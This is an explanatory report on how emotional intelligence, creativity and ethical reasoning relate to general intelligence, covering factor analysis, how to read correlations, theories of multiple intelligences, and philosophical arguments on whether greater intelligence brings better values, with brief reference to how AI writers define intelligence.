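# Emotional intelligence, creativity and ethical reasoning: how they relate to general intelligence in people and in machines

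## What intelligence tests measure and how to read a correlation

General intelligence is the name psychologists give to what people's scores on different mental tests have in common. People who know many words also tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at finding the rule behind a row of shapes, although the tasks look unrelated. Most people consider emotional intelligence, creativity and ethical reasoning signs of a capable mind, but standard intelligence tests hardly measure them. Psychologists have long asked whether these three are correlated with the abilities that the tests do measure, and machines that score well on reasoning problems have renewed interest in the question.

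Are very bright people also more likely to read other people's feelings well, have original ideas, or think carefully about right and wrong? Nearly all the evidence comes in the form of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group of people. It runs from −1 (one score falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both scores rise together in a perfect straight line). Most correlations in this field lie between 0 and .6, and they are easy to misread.

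### From school marks to g

The idea of general intelligence began with a table of correlations. Charles Spearman published it in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) while he was still a graduate student (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*). He took the rankings of boys at a preparatory school in classics, French, English and mathematics, and added a ranking of their musical talent and a laboratory test of how finely each boy could tell two tones apart. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of measures. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from .40 to .83.

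Positive correlations could have had many sources, but Spearman was struck by their order. Classics correlated most strongly with the other subjects, followed by French, English and mathematics, and the order was almost the same when he compared these four subjects with music or with tone discrimination. Music and tone discrimination correlated at only .40, less than music did with classics (.63) or mathematics (.51). If the boys' results had depended on separate abilities, those two measures should have had the strongest correlation of all, because both draw on a good musical ear. Spearman concluded that such different activities correlate because they all draw, to varying degrees, on one common function, which he later called *g*.

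His evidence was thin by modern standards. He based the correlations with tone discrimination on just 22 boys. But the central finding has held up about as well as anything in psychology. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies, including some by researchers who had said they found no general factor. Test scores correlated positively in every study, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold.

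### What factor analysis does

Factor analysis derives g from such a table by looking for the smallest number of underlying quantities that could reproduce the correlations. The table below is an invented example with four tests and numbers chosen to give a simple result.

| | Shape puzzles | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Copying symbols at speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape puzzles | – | | | |
| Vocabulary | .56 | – | | |
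| Arithmetic | .48 | .42 | – | |
| Copying symbols at speed | .40 | .35 | .30 | – |
| **Loading on g** | **.80** | **.70** | **.60** | **.50** |

The bottom row shows each test's loading, which is its correlation with the common factor. If the factor is all that two tests share, their correlation must equal the product of their loadings, so shape puzzles and vocabulary should correlate at .80 × .70, which is .56. The researcher starts with the correlations and has to work backwards to the loadings. For shape puzzles, the researcher multiplies their correlations with vocabulary and arithmetic (.56 × .48) and divides by the correlation between those two tests (.42). The result is .64, and the loading is its square root, .80. Using vocabulary and copying symbols also gives .64 (.56 × .40 ÷ .35), as does using the one remaining pair.

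That agreement tests whether one factor can explain the correlations. With three tests there is only one way to do the calculation, so a single factor fits any data. A fourth test allows different calculations that can disagree, so a one-factor account can fail. The results never agree perfectly in real data, so software searches for the loadings that fit best.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the differences in its scores that goes with the factor. For the four invented tests the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, or about 44 per cent on average. Carroll's general factor accounted for around 40 per cent in real data, sometimes more. Some writers quote higher figures, such as the 40 to 60 per cent in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Part of the gap arises because Krakauer's range is for the first principal component, a weighted sum of the test scores that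 includes some of what is specific to each test as well as what the tests share. In the invented table, this component would account for 57 per cent.

Krakauer notes that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. If g accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in people's test scores, that doesn't mean 40 per cent of any one person's mind is g, just as genes can account for 80 per cent of the variation in height without accounting for 80 per cent of one person's height. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that g may reflect a real mechanism in the brain that causes good performance, or may only summarise performance that has many causes. It seems settled that g is not an accident of the particular tests used. Deary and colleagues report that when the same people take two quite different sets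 of tests, the two g factors correlate highly and rank people in much the same order.

### The hierarchy below g

We can add a fifth test to the invented table, reading comprehension, with a loading of .70. Its correlation with vocabulary should be .49. If it is .70 instead, the extra correlation means that the two tests share something besides g, presumably skill with language.

Real data contain many such clusters, and they disproved Spearman's first version of the theory, in which every test measured only g and something unique to itself. For some decades they also seemed to cast doubt on g. Researchers then noticed that the clusters correlate with each other, so a factor analysis of the clusters can recover g at a higher level.

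Most psychologists now use this three-level model. Narrow skills, each closely tied to a particular kind of test, are at the bottom. Broad abilities such as memory, processing speed and verbal ability are in the middle, and g is at the top. The best-known version is named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and Carroll. McGrew (2023) points out in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that the three never agreed on everything, and that Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction with no ability behind it. Researchers also disagree about how many broad abilities there are. Bryan and Mayer (2021) put the number at 10 to 15 in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, while *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* puts it at 17.

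The two broad abilities that matter most for the rest of this report are fluid and crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems, where earlier learning gives little help. Crystallised intelligence is acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary and general information. *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence* (Völker, 2020) measured both in students in Trier. For fluid intelligence, the students continued number sequences, found the missing piece in a three-by-three grid of figures, and picked the conclusion that followed from two statements. For crystallised intelligence, they completed definitions, found nouns in jumbled letters and chose synonyms. The two abilities correlate, but average scores on vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady from young adulthood into old age, while average scores on abstract reasoning and speed decline.

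Bryan and Mayer put the average correlation between broad mental abilities at about .30 to .50. They reasonably attribute the long argument over whether there is one intelligence or many to these moderate values. The argument would have been settled in Spearman's favor if the correlations were near 1, or against him if they were near 0.

### How strong is a correlation of .25?

Scientists measure distance from the average in standard deviations, a unit of spread. On an IQ scale, where the average is 100, one standard deviation is 15 points, so a person with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average and outscores about 98 people in 100. The best guess for that person's distance from the average on another trait is two standard deviations multiplied by *r*, the correlation between g and that trait. If *r* is .25, the best guess is half a standard deviation above average, ahead of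 about 69 people in 100.

Squaring *r* gives the proportion of variance that two measures share (variance is the square of the standard deviation). For an *r* of .25, this is about 6 per cent. The third reading, perhaps the most natural, is how often the person with the higher g in a randomly chosen pair also scores higher on the other trait. The teaching note *CL* (Wuensch, 2015) gives a formula for this by the statistician William Dunlap, which assumes that both traits follow a bell curve: the arcsine of *r* divided by π, plus one half. For an *r* of .25, the result is 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

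If intelligence and another trait correlate at .60, a person two standard deviations above average in intelligence would be expected to score 1.2 standard deviations above average on the other trait, ahead of roughly 88 people in 100. The two measures share 36 per cent of their variance, and the more intelligent of two people scores higher on the other trait about 70 per cent of the time.

| *r* | Best guess for someone 2 SD above average on g | Shared variance | Brighter of two people also scores higher |
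|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 0.2 SD above average | 1% | 53% |
| .25 | 0.5 SD | 6% | 58% |
| .40 | 0.8 SD | 16% | 63% |
| .60 | 1.2 SD | 36% | 70% |
| .80 | 1.6 SD | 64% | 80% |

Whether a correlation of .25 is large depends on what it is compared with. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) gives some familiar correlations for comparison. Taking a drug like ibuprofen correlates with pain relief at about .14, sex with body weight at .26, height with weight at .44, and sex with height at .67. The average of 708 pooled correlations from social and personality psychology was .19. By that standard .25 is respectable. It is about as strong as the tendency of men to weigh more than women, which is easy to notice in general but a poor guide to any one person's weight.

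Funder and Ozer also warn against the shared-variance figure, which critics use to make a finding look small, as in "only 6 per cent". In their example, a player tosses a 5-cent coin and a 10-cent coin and keeps whichever land heads. The 10-cent coin matters twice as much to the winnings, and its correlation with them is twice as high, at .89 against .45. Squaring those correlations gives 80 and 20 per cent, which makes the 10-cent coin seem to matter four times as much. Shared variance is useful in factor analysis, where the shares need to add up, but *r* is a better guide to how well one trait predicts another.

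Small correlations can also matter a great deal across many people and many years. Deary and colleagues put the correlation between childhood test scores and later mortality at only about .15 to .20, yet people who score 15 IQ points higher in youth have a 20 to 25 per cent lower risk of death and of several major illnesses over the following decades.

### Correcting for measurement error

No test is perfectly accurate. People guess, sleep badly or misread a question, and this weakens the correlation between two tests because luck on one is unrelated to luck on the other. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this kind of error with students who are asked their age. Each student first tosses a coin in secret, then adds a year for heads or subtracts one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but the average of many answers from the same student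 would be close to the truth.

The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Researchers can estimate it by giving two equivalent versions of a test and correlating the results. Spearman saw that two reliabilities are enough to work out what the correlation would be if both measures were free of error:

corrected *r* = observed *r* ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

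If two tests have an observed correlation of .25 and reliabilities of .80 and .60, the product of the reliabilities is .48, its square root is about .69, and the corrected correlation is .25 ÷ .69, or about .36. The corrected figure estimates the latent correlation, which is the correlation between the underlying traits. Studies that fit statistical models to several tests at once usually report latent correlations directly, so a correlation of .25 in one article and .36 in another may be the same result. The raw correlation is the right one for predicting a person's score on one test from her score on another, while the latent correlation is the right one for judging how far two abilities overlap.

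The correction can produce a correlation that is too high. When Spearman applied it to the link between intelligence and the sharpness of the senses, he got 1.01 at a village school and 1.04 at the preparatory school, though no true correlation can exceed 1. At the village school, his stand-in for the reliability of the sensory measures was only .25, and dividing by the square root of such a small number magnifies any error in it. He averaged these figures with results from another method, got 1.00, and concluded that the two capacities coincided completely, which was far too strong a claim for such data. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker is more cautious, saying that the correction can help show whether a low correlation comes from poor measurement but does not replace measuring well. A large gap between the raw and corrected figures is a reason to examine the tests.

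### Restriction of range

Correlations also shrink when the people in a study are too much alike. Imagine an employer who ranks applicants by g and hires the top half. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, work through this case. The spread of g among those hired falls to .60 of what it was among the applicants. If *u* stands for that ratio, the correlation among those hired becomes

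restricted *r* = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 + (*u*² − 1) × *r*²)

A correlation of .60 among all applicants drops to .41 among the people hired, and one of .25 drops to .15. This happens because the data no longer include the lower half of the range, not because the traits have changed.

This matters because much psychology research relies on university students. Völker's 188 participants all attended one university, and nearly all had the school qualification for university entrance. If such a group varies less in g than the public does, correlations measured in it understate those in the public.

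Researchers disagree about how much a restricted range lowers a correlation. Sackett and colleagues argue that researchers on hiring have applied statistical corrections for it far too freely, inflating many published correlations by .10 to .20. They argue that the right correction depends on how people were selected. When an employer selects on something other than g, such as an interview, the spread of g shrinks only to the extent that g correlates with the interview. If that correlation is .50 or less, g keeps at least .90 of its original spread unless the employer rejects about nine applicants in ten. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the older corrections and rejects the conclusion that intelligence predicts job performance much less well than psychologists had thought. Selection by universities may narrow the range of g more than interviews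 do, because universities select on school results, and Deary and colleagues cite correlations of up to .8 between intelligence at 11 and examination results at 16. Some allowance for restricted range is therefore reasonable in a student sample, but a correction that doubles the correlation is suspect.

### What people can do and what they tend to do

A correlation is of little use if either score measures the wrong thing, which happens often with emotional, creative and moral qualities. An intelligence test is a performance test. It sets tasks with right and wrong answers, so people cannot raise their scores by thinking well of themselves. Many measures of emotional intelligence are instead questionnaires on which people rate how well statements such as "I quickly notice when a friend is upset" describe them. Someone who agrees strongly may be perceptive, but may also just be confident or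 mistaken.

Psychologists use "ability emotional intelligence" to mean skill on scored tasks, and "trait emotional intelligence" to mean people's descriptions of their own emotional tendencies. When Bryan and Mayer compared emotional and social abilities with other kinds of intelligence, they excluded self-judgement scales. A low correlation between g and a self-report questionnaire is weak evidence about emotional skill, because the questionnaire doesn't test that skill.

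The methods differ because they measure different things. An ability is what a person can do when she tries, while a tendency is what she usually does. These often differ, as when a man knows exactly what would calm an angry colleague but says something hurtful anyway. There are similar gaps in creativity, where thinking of many unusual uses for a brick in a laboratory test is quite different from writing a novel, and in ethics, where a person may justify a moral judgement with great skill and then behave badly.

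Even performance tests can mix ability with tendency. The test of emotional competence that Völker used presents difficult situations at work and offers several responses. For the parts on handling emotions, the instructions ask people to choose what they would most likely do, which is a question about tendency, but the scoring rewards the more effective strategies. The part on regulating one's own feelings was the least related to everything else Völker measured. The instructions may not be the reason, since the part on managing other people's feelings used similar ones and did correlate with some of the intelligence tests. A test's instructions and scoring are a better guide than its name to whether it measures ability or tendency.

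### Neither cause nor necessity

Even a correlation from good tests and a broad sample doesn't show why two things go together. Intelligence and length of schooling, for example, correlate strongly. Deary and colleagues think this is probably both because brighter children stay in education longer and because education raises intelligence a little. A third factor, such as having well-off parents, could also affect both. A correlation between g and emotional skill could have similar explanations. Reasoning power might help people work out what others feel, a good education might improve both, or the emotional test might use such difficult words that it is partly a vocabulary test.

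A correlation also does not make one ability a requirement for the other. Musical talent was correlated with school performance in Spearman's data, yet he noted that the best musician in the school was "far from standing high intellectually". He added that a correlation measures a tendency, which allows for such exceptions and can be used to predict how common they will be. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 30 per cent of people with an IQ of 130 will be below average on the other trait when the correlation is .25, and about 7 per cent when it is .60.

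A correlation near zero between two abilities can also mislead, because one may still depend on the other. People need eyesight to take a written vocabulary test, but nearly every adult who takes one can see the page, so differences in eyesight account for almost none of the differences in their scores.

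## One general ability or several intelligences

Psychologists agree that scores on mental tests correlate, but they have long disagreed about why. Some think people use one general ability in everything they do with their minds, including making friends and making art. Others think people have several intelligences and that ordinary tests measure only one or two. Writers on artificial intelligence mostly sound as if they believe in a general ability, although they often mean something different by "intelligence".

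### The case for a general ability

Spearman came to think of g as a kind of mental energy that the whole brain shares, with a separate engine for each kind of task (*The Abilities of Man*, 1927). Translating Latin and judging a stranger's character use different engines but draw on the same energy, and some tasks need more of it than others. If so, almost any mental task that needs enough of this energy can measure g, whatever the task's content. Spearman called this the indifference of the indicator.

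Robert Thorndike tested a related idea in 1987 with vocational tests for military recruits. He assembled six sets of eight tests, added each of 17 further tests to every set, and compared the g loadings of those 17 across the sets. The median correlation between the loadings was .83. How much g a test requires therefore seems to depend mostly on the test itself, and much less on the other tests in the set.

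Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of g in the late twentieth century, argued in *The g Factor* (1998) that g is what remains of the differences between people once the content of particular tests is removed, rather than a body of knowledge or a skill. If g is not specific to words or numbers, there is no obvious reason for its influence to be limited to them. Carroll's hierarchy places creative ability under g, alongside reasoning and memory, as a broad ability to produce ideas quickly and with originality. None of the three had much data on emotional skill, so extending g to it was an extrapolation, though from a very large number of other abilities.

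Defenders of g also reject the charge that it is merely academic. Garik and Hunt (2012), in *An Introduction to Multiple Intelligences*, quote the sociologist Linda Gottfredson's 1997 definition of intelligence, which covers reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Under this definition, intelligence is "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test taking smarts", and it includes making sense of one's surroundings and working out what to do. Gottfredson came to the subject by studying work, running factor analyses on the attributes of occupations rather than the abilities of workers.

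### What AI writers mean by intelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms the most capable people at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are much worse than a person at many others. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By the same reasoning, a machine that surpassed every mathematician but could not hold a conversation would not be a superintelligence.

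Luke Muehlhauser's *FAI FAQ draft*, written around 2011 about "friendly" (safe and beneficial) AI, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He took the idea from AI researcher Shane Legg's survey of dozens of definitions. The definition names no particular abilities, and his examples of what human intelligence achieves include arts, philosophy and political systems as well as mathematics and machines. One reader objected that viruses and cockroaches achieve their goals in more environments than people do. Another proposed requiring a wide range of goals as well. Under either version, charm and algebra count equally, to the extent that they help the agent achieve its goals.

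Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses the word in this broad sense. Alexander argued that persuasion is a skill, though a different kind from proving theorems, and that an intellect far enough beyond ours might master it without having normal human emotions. He therefore saw no reason to expect machines to be like the nerdy humans people often imagine, brilliant with technology and clueless with people.

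None of this is evidence for g. We could define an all-round athlete as someone who excels at running, swimming and throwing, but that definition would not tell us whether fast runners throw well. Bostrom's definition likewise includes social skill without showing that it accompanies the other abilities. Alexander predicts what a sufficiently powerful mind could learn, and that prediction could be true even if persuasion and mathematics were uncorrelated in people. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence and spends little space on defining it. Spearman's g is just as easy to confuse with success at goals in general, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

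### Thurstone's primary abilities

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, developed the first serious rival to g from the same kind of data. He looked for clusters of tests that each measured one ability, instead of starting with what all the tests had in common. In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (Thurstone and Thurstone, 1941), he and his wife Thelma analysed sixty tests taken by eighth-grade children and regarded six "primary mental abilities" as clearly established.

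The distinctions were fine enough to separate the ability to understand words from the ability to produce them quickly, at least in these children. In one test the children picked a word's synonym from a printed list, and in another they supplied three synonyms for an easy adjective. The first test loaded at .68 on verbal comprehension and close to zero on word fluency, while the second loaded at .51 on word fluency and close to zero on comprehension.

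The Thurstones thought it strange that psychologists, who worked every day with children who could not read or had particular trouble with numbers, still summed up each child in a single score. They accepted an IQ as an average of several tests but objected to the belief that the average measures some basic unity. They wanted schools to give each child a profile of six scores, from which anyone who needed an average could calculate one.

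Then they correlated the six abilities with one another. All fifteen correlations were positive, averaging about .25, and one general factor accounted for most of them.

| Primary ability | Typical task | Loading on the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Picking a word's synonym | .72 |
| Reasoning | Finding the rule behind a series of letters | .63 |
| Word fluency | Writing words with a given first letter | .62 |
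| Space | Turning a figure over in the imagination | .50 |
| Number | Simple arithmetic | .40 |
| Rote memory | Learning pairs of words and numbers | .14 |

As in the invented example earlier, multiplying two abilities' loadings on the general factor gives their predicted correlation. For verbal comprehension and reasoning, this is .72 × .63, or .45, and the actual correlation was .42. The largest error was for space and reasoning, where the predicted correlation was .32 and the children's scores correlated at .43.

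Thurstone and Thurstone conceded that these findings seemed to support Spearman, though they added that he might not accept the support because he had been so critical of their work. They had found lower correlations in adults and wondered whether the general factor is stronger in children. But their first large study had used college students who volunteered, and a narrow range of ability would also lower the correlations. The six abilities were still distinct after the general factor was found. Rote memory was almost unrelated to it, so a teacher could have learned little from a child's average about how easily that child memorized a list.

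### Gardner's eight intelligences

Howard Gardner started from different evidence. In the 1970s he studied patients with brain damage, and also how children learn to sing, draw and tell stories. Some of the patients could no longer read words but could still read numbers, name objects and write. In *Frames of Mind*, Gardner (1983) argued that the mind is more like a set of computers that work somewhat independently than like one general-purpose computer. He wrote in a later introduction that he could have called these intelligences abilities or gifts, but that a book called *Seven Talents* would not have received the same attention.

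In *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, Gardner and Moran (2006) define an intelligence as a biological and psychological potential to process information, which a culture can activate to solve problems or make things it values. Gardner counts eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic, naturalistic (telling kinds of things apart, originally plants and animals), interpersonal (processing information about other people) and intrapersonal (processing information about oneself).

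To count as an intelligence, an ability has to do well against eight criteria, which the psychology wiki on Fandom lists. Brain damage should be able to isolate it. It should have a place in evolutionary history, a set of core operations, a characteristic course of development, and a symbol system that can express it, as notation does for music. There should be prodigies or savants with exceptional levels of it. It should also have support from experimental psychology and from psychometrics, the field that studies tests and their correlations.

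So the positive manifold bears directly on only one of Gardner's eight criteria. This is a strength of his position, because abilities can correlate across healthy people and still be separable. For example, people with strong arms tend to have strong legs, but someone can break a leg and keep the full use of both arms.

The theory counts understanding other people as an intelligence, but Gardner and Moran exclude empathy, which they class as an emotional capacity rather than a way of processing information. The eight intelligences do not include moral judgement. They also do not include creativity, because several of them can serve artistic ends. The theory describes creators as people whose mix of intelligences fits an existing field badly, but in a way that proves fruitful.

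The theory does predict that scores on tests of different intelligences should be relatively independent. Beth Visser tested this prediction in her thesis research, which she published with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon in 2006 as *Beyond g*. She gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences, a separate test of general ability and a personality questionnaire. She used nonverbal tests in most of the domains so that verbal skill alone would not produce correlations between the scores.

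The scores correlated positively with one another and showed a large general factor, which reflects what the tests had in common. Every test of a purely cognitive ability, including the interpersonal tests, correlated significantly with the separate measure of general ability. The two tests with the highest loadings on the general factor were a test of mathematical reasoning and a classification task from the naturalistic domain, which Gardner treats as different intelligences. The musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with general ability.

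The musical result seems inconsistent with Spearman's finding that schoolboys' rank in music correlated with their marks in classics at .63. The school's music rankings may have reflected effort and general impressions as well as musical ability, so Visser's tests are probably the better guide. Riot IQ's *The g Factor vs. Gardner's Multiple Intelligences*, a page from a company that sells an intelligence test, treats the study as a refutation of Gardner. But it also reports the published conclusion that each domain combines g with other mental abilities, which is compatible with much of what Gardner noticed.

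In a passage quoted in Riot IQ's *Are There Multiple Intelligences in the Human Mind?*, Gardner grants that almost all tests of ability correlate at least a little, a pattern called the positive manifold. He and Moran respond that most tests are unfair to the intelligences they are meant to measure, because bodily intelligence should be assessed through movement and interpersonal intelligence through dealings with people. This is a reasonable complaint, and Visser's study cannot fully rule it out. They also suggest that correlations might show how the intelligences interact, which is a much weaker argument. If low correlations show that the intelligences are separate and high ones show that they interact, no correlation could count against the theory. Gardner has also decided not to develop tests himself, partly for fear that schools would label children "music smart" or "interpersonally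 stupid".

### Sternberg's three abilities

Robert Sternberg was more willing to build tests. In *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (2005), he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in life, given one's society and culture, by combining analytical, creative and practical abilities. People need creative ability to have ideas, analytical ability to judge whether they are good, and practical ability to carry them out and persuade others of their worth. He thinks conventional tests measure memory and analytical ability but largely miss creative and practical ability.

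In his creative problems, people reason from strange premises, such as solving an analogy as if money fell off trees. His practical tests concern tacit knowledge, which is what a person needs to know to do well in a particular setting but is not explicitly taught. For example, a salesperson might read about a cheap photocopier that is not selling and rate several ways to sell the stock.

Sternberg reports that tacit-knowledge scores do not correlate with conventional intelligence tests but predict job performance at least as well. Tests of tacit knowledge for academics and for managers correlated with each other at about .5, which suggested a general practical ability separate from g. In a Kenyan village, he and his colleagues tested 85 children on the herbal medicines that villagers use against infections. The children's knowledge of the medicines was unrelated to their fluid intelligence,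 and those who knew more scored lower on vocabulary tests. The researchers' explanation was that families expected some children to succeed at school and others to farm, and the children put their effort into one or the other. Sternberg concluded that the general factor may be due in good part to Western schooling, which teaches every child a bit of everything.

In *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, Gottfredson (2003) reviewed the case for a general practical intelligence that rivals general intelligence (g) and found almost no support for it. She accused Sternberg and his colleagues of ignoring contrary evidence and reporting results selectively. Their evidence on what tacit knowledge correlates with came from a few studies, most of them poorly documented, in five occupations. She argued that these studies, whatever they found, could not refute g's status as the only highly general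 mental ability.

Sternberg replied in the same issue of the journal *Intelligence* by defending his whole research programme, and Gottfredson answered him. The programme certainly extends beyond five occupations, but it may not show what he wants it to show, and some of his own results raise difficulties.

In a study of 562 military leaders, a test of tacit knowledge about military leadership predicted how effective others rated them to be, and a conventional intelligence test did not. But Sternberg also reports that a tacit-knowledge test designed for managers failed to predict the ratings. If practical intelligence were general, that test should have predicted them to some degree. The military test seems instead to measure knowledge of a particular job, which is valuable and which no defender of g denies.

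Sternberg's best-known factor analysis, of 326 American high school students, produced analytical, creative and practical factors that did not correlate with one another. He attributes this to the essays in the test battery. The multiple-choice tests correlated substantially with each other, whichever ability they were meant to measure, and only weakly with the essays. Essays may draw on other abilities, but they are also hard to mark consistently, and unreliable marking lowers correlations.

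A larger study of 3,252 students in the United States, Finland and Spain used only the multiple-choice part, and the model that fitted best had three factors that were allowed to correlate. Sternberg counts this against g, because a model with a general factor fitted relatively poorly. But when three factors all correlate positively, the correlations are almost always compatible with a general factor above them, for the same reason that a single factor fits any three tests. The study is evidence that g is not the only factor, which Carroll would have accepted, but it cannot show that g is absent.

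His work on social intelligence is too small to settle much. Forty people looked at photographs and judged whether a couple was real or posed, and which of two people was the other's supervisor. Their scores did not correlate with their scores on conventional tests. But with 40 people, a correlation has to reach about .31 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of .25 would usually have gone undetected. The two photograph tasks did not correlate with each other either, which fits a single social intelligence no better than it fits g.

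Scores on the creative problems correlated with scores on conventional tests, and the correlation was stronger when the conventional test was more novel, so the problems measure something close to fluid intelligence. Sternberg's strongest contribution is probably the Kenyan study. It shows that the correlation between two kinds of knowledge can depend on how a community divides its children's time, though it does not refute g.

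### Goleman's claim about emotional intelligence

The idea of several intelligences reached its largest audience through the bestseller *Emotional Intelligence: Why It Can Matter More Than IQ* (1995) by Daniel Goleman, a psychologist and science journalist. Goleman drew on Gardner's interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligences and on the work of the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer, who had introduced emotional intelligence as a scientific concept in 1990. His version of emotional intelligence included knowing one's own emotions, managing them, motivating oneself, recognising emotions in others and handling relationships.

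Goleman argued that IQ accounts for at most about 20 per cent of what determines success in life, which leaves 80 per cent to other things. The 20 per cent is a share of variance and corresponds to a correlation of about .45, roughly the correlation between height and weight. Few single traits predict something as broad as success in life that well. The other 80 per cent includes luck, health, family money, personality and errors in measuring success, so it is not a measure of emotional intelligence.

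A narrower version of Goleman's claim is quite plausible. Lawyers and doctors have passed years of examinations, so they vary less in intelligence than the general population, and skill with people could well predict success among them better than intelligence does. This would depend on the group, and it would be compatible with a strong general factor in the population as a whole. Goleman's list also mixes abilities, such as recognising fear in a face, with tendencies, such as motivating oneself, and intelligence tests were never designed to measure tendencies.

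### What each view predicts

If the theory of a general ability is right, people with higher g should do better on scored tests of emotional skill, creative thinking and moral reasoning, and the correlations should be highest for the tasks that need the most reasoning. If Gardner or Sternberg is right, the correlations should be near zero, or at least clearly lower than those between ordinary mental abilities. Results in between can be compared with the Thurstones' loadings. An emotional or creative ability with a latent correlation of .40 with g would be about as closely tied to general intelligence as number ability was in the schoolchildren they tested, and arithmetic is widely accepted as a mental ability. An ability with a correlation of .14 would be about as closely tied to general intelligence as rote memory was.

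If Spearman is right that abilities draw on a shared supply, a machine built to reason better would also become more inventive and better with people. On Gardner's view of the mind as separate computers, each ability would need its own design or training, so a machine could be superb at mathematics and poor at reading a face. Deep Blue, which Muehlhauser's draft mentions, beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. It shows that a machine can have one ability without the others, but its engineers built it only for chess. Systems that learn from a broad range of material are a better test, because their abilities could rise together or separately as they improve.

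The definitions also differ on whether an agent's goals count towards its intelligence. Muehlhauser's definition measures how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are, so a machine could pursue a worthless or cruel goal with great intelligence. Sternberg holds that a judgement of someone's intelligence should consider whether the person has chosen worthwhile goals.

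## Two views on whether greater intelligence brings better values

The difference between Sternberg and Muehlhauser over goals reflects a much older disagreement about whether an agent that understands more will also want better things. Many people assume it will, and Myers and Everett (2026) found in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* that they extend this assumption to machines. Philosophers have defended versions of this view since ancient Greece. Others follow the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume in thinking that intelligence helps agents get what they want but does not determine what they want.

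### How understanding might improve values

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong willingly. He reasons that everyone wants what is good, so a person who chooses something bad must have mistaken it for something good and would choose differently if she knew better. Plato built a political theory on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's reading of the *Republic*, in which rulers can have unchecked power because their knowledge of what is good is enough to make them pursue it, whatever else they want. Contemporary philosophers reject such a strong claim, since people who are depressed or weak-willed often know what they ought to do and still don't do it.

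Immanuel Kant connected morality with reason in a different way. He held that an act is permissible only if the person could want everyone to follow the same rule. Someone who borrows money with a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone made such promises, nobody would lend. Kant thought this requirement applies to every rational being, and that recognising it can move a person to act without help from any desire. But he did not think cleverness makes people good. At the start of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he warns that intelligence and self-control can be extremely harmful in someone with a bad will. Reason, as he understood it, includes the capacity to choose ends on principle as well as skill at solving problems.

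The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from less. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he assumed only a rational agent that acts for some purpose of its own, good or bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his argument as a series of claims that any such agent has to accept:

1. Freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me, because I can't achieve my purposes without them.
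2. I must therefore have them.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. This amounts to claiming that I have a right to them.
5. I claim this right only because I am an agent with purposes, so I have to accept that all agents have it.

A burglar, for example, values burglary at least enough to choose it. He cannot succeed at it, or at anything else, if someone locks him up or starves him. If he accepted that others may do this to him, he would contradict his own view that he must have freedom and well-being. But his victims are agents too, so he has to grant them the rights he claims for himself. Gewirth concluded that everyone must respect the freedom and well-being of the people their actions affect, and called this the Principle of Generic Consistency.

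The move from the fourth claim to the fifth is the hardest to accept. A chess player who wants to win has to admit that her opponent has just as good a reason to want the same, but she doesn't have to help him. A burglar could likewise admit that his victims have every reason to demand security, without having any reason of his own to provide it. Beyleveld (1991) wrote a book defending Gewirth that went through all the published criticisms and blamed most philosophers' resistance on misunderstandings of the method. Even if Gewirth's argument succeeds, it shows only that rational agents must believe that all agents have rights, and an agent could notice an inconsistency in its beliefs and carry on regardless.

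The view that reason leads every thinker to the same morality faces another difficulty. *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason* notes that Gewirth claimed the same logical status for his principle as Kant did for his, but finds Gewirth's principle incompatible with Kant's rule that we should treat humanity "never merely as a means".

Peter Singer relies more on biology and history. His book *The expanding circle*, first published in 1981, argues that altruism began as an inherited drive to protect relatives and members of one's own community, but that "reason can master our genes" and has turned altruism into an ethic that people choose. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to each other, and since "it suits me" persuades nobody, they need reasons that do not favour the speaker, such as a rule that treats all members alike. Once they reason like this, they struggle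 to explain why the rule should stop at the edge of the tribe, and they are eventually led to give equal weight to everyone's interests.

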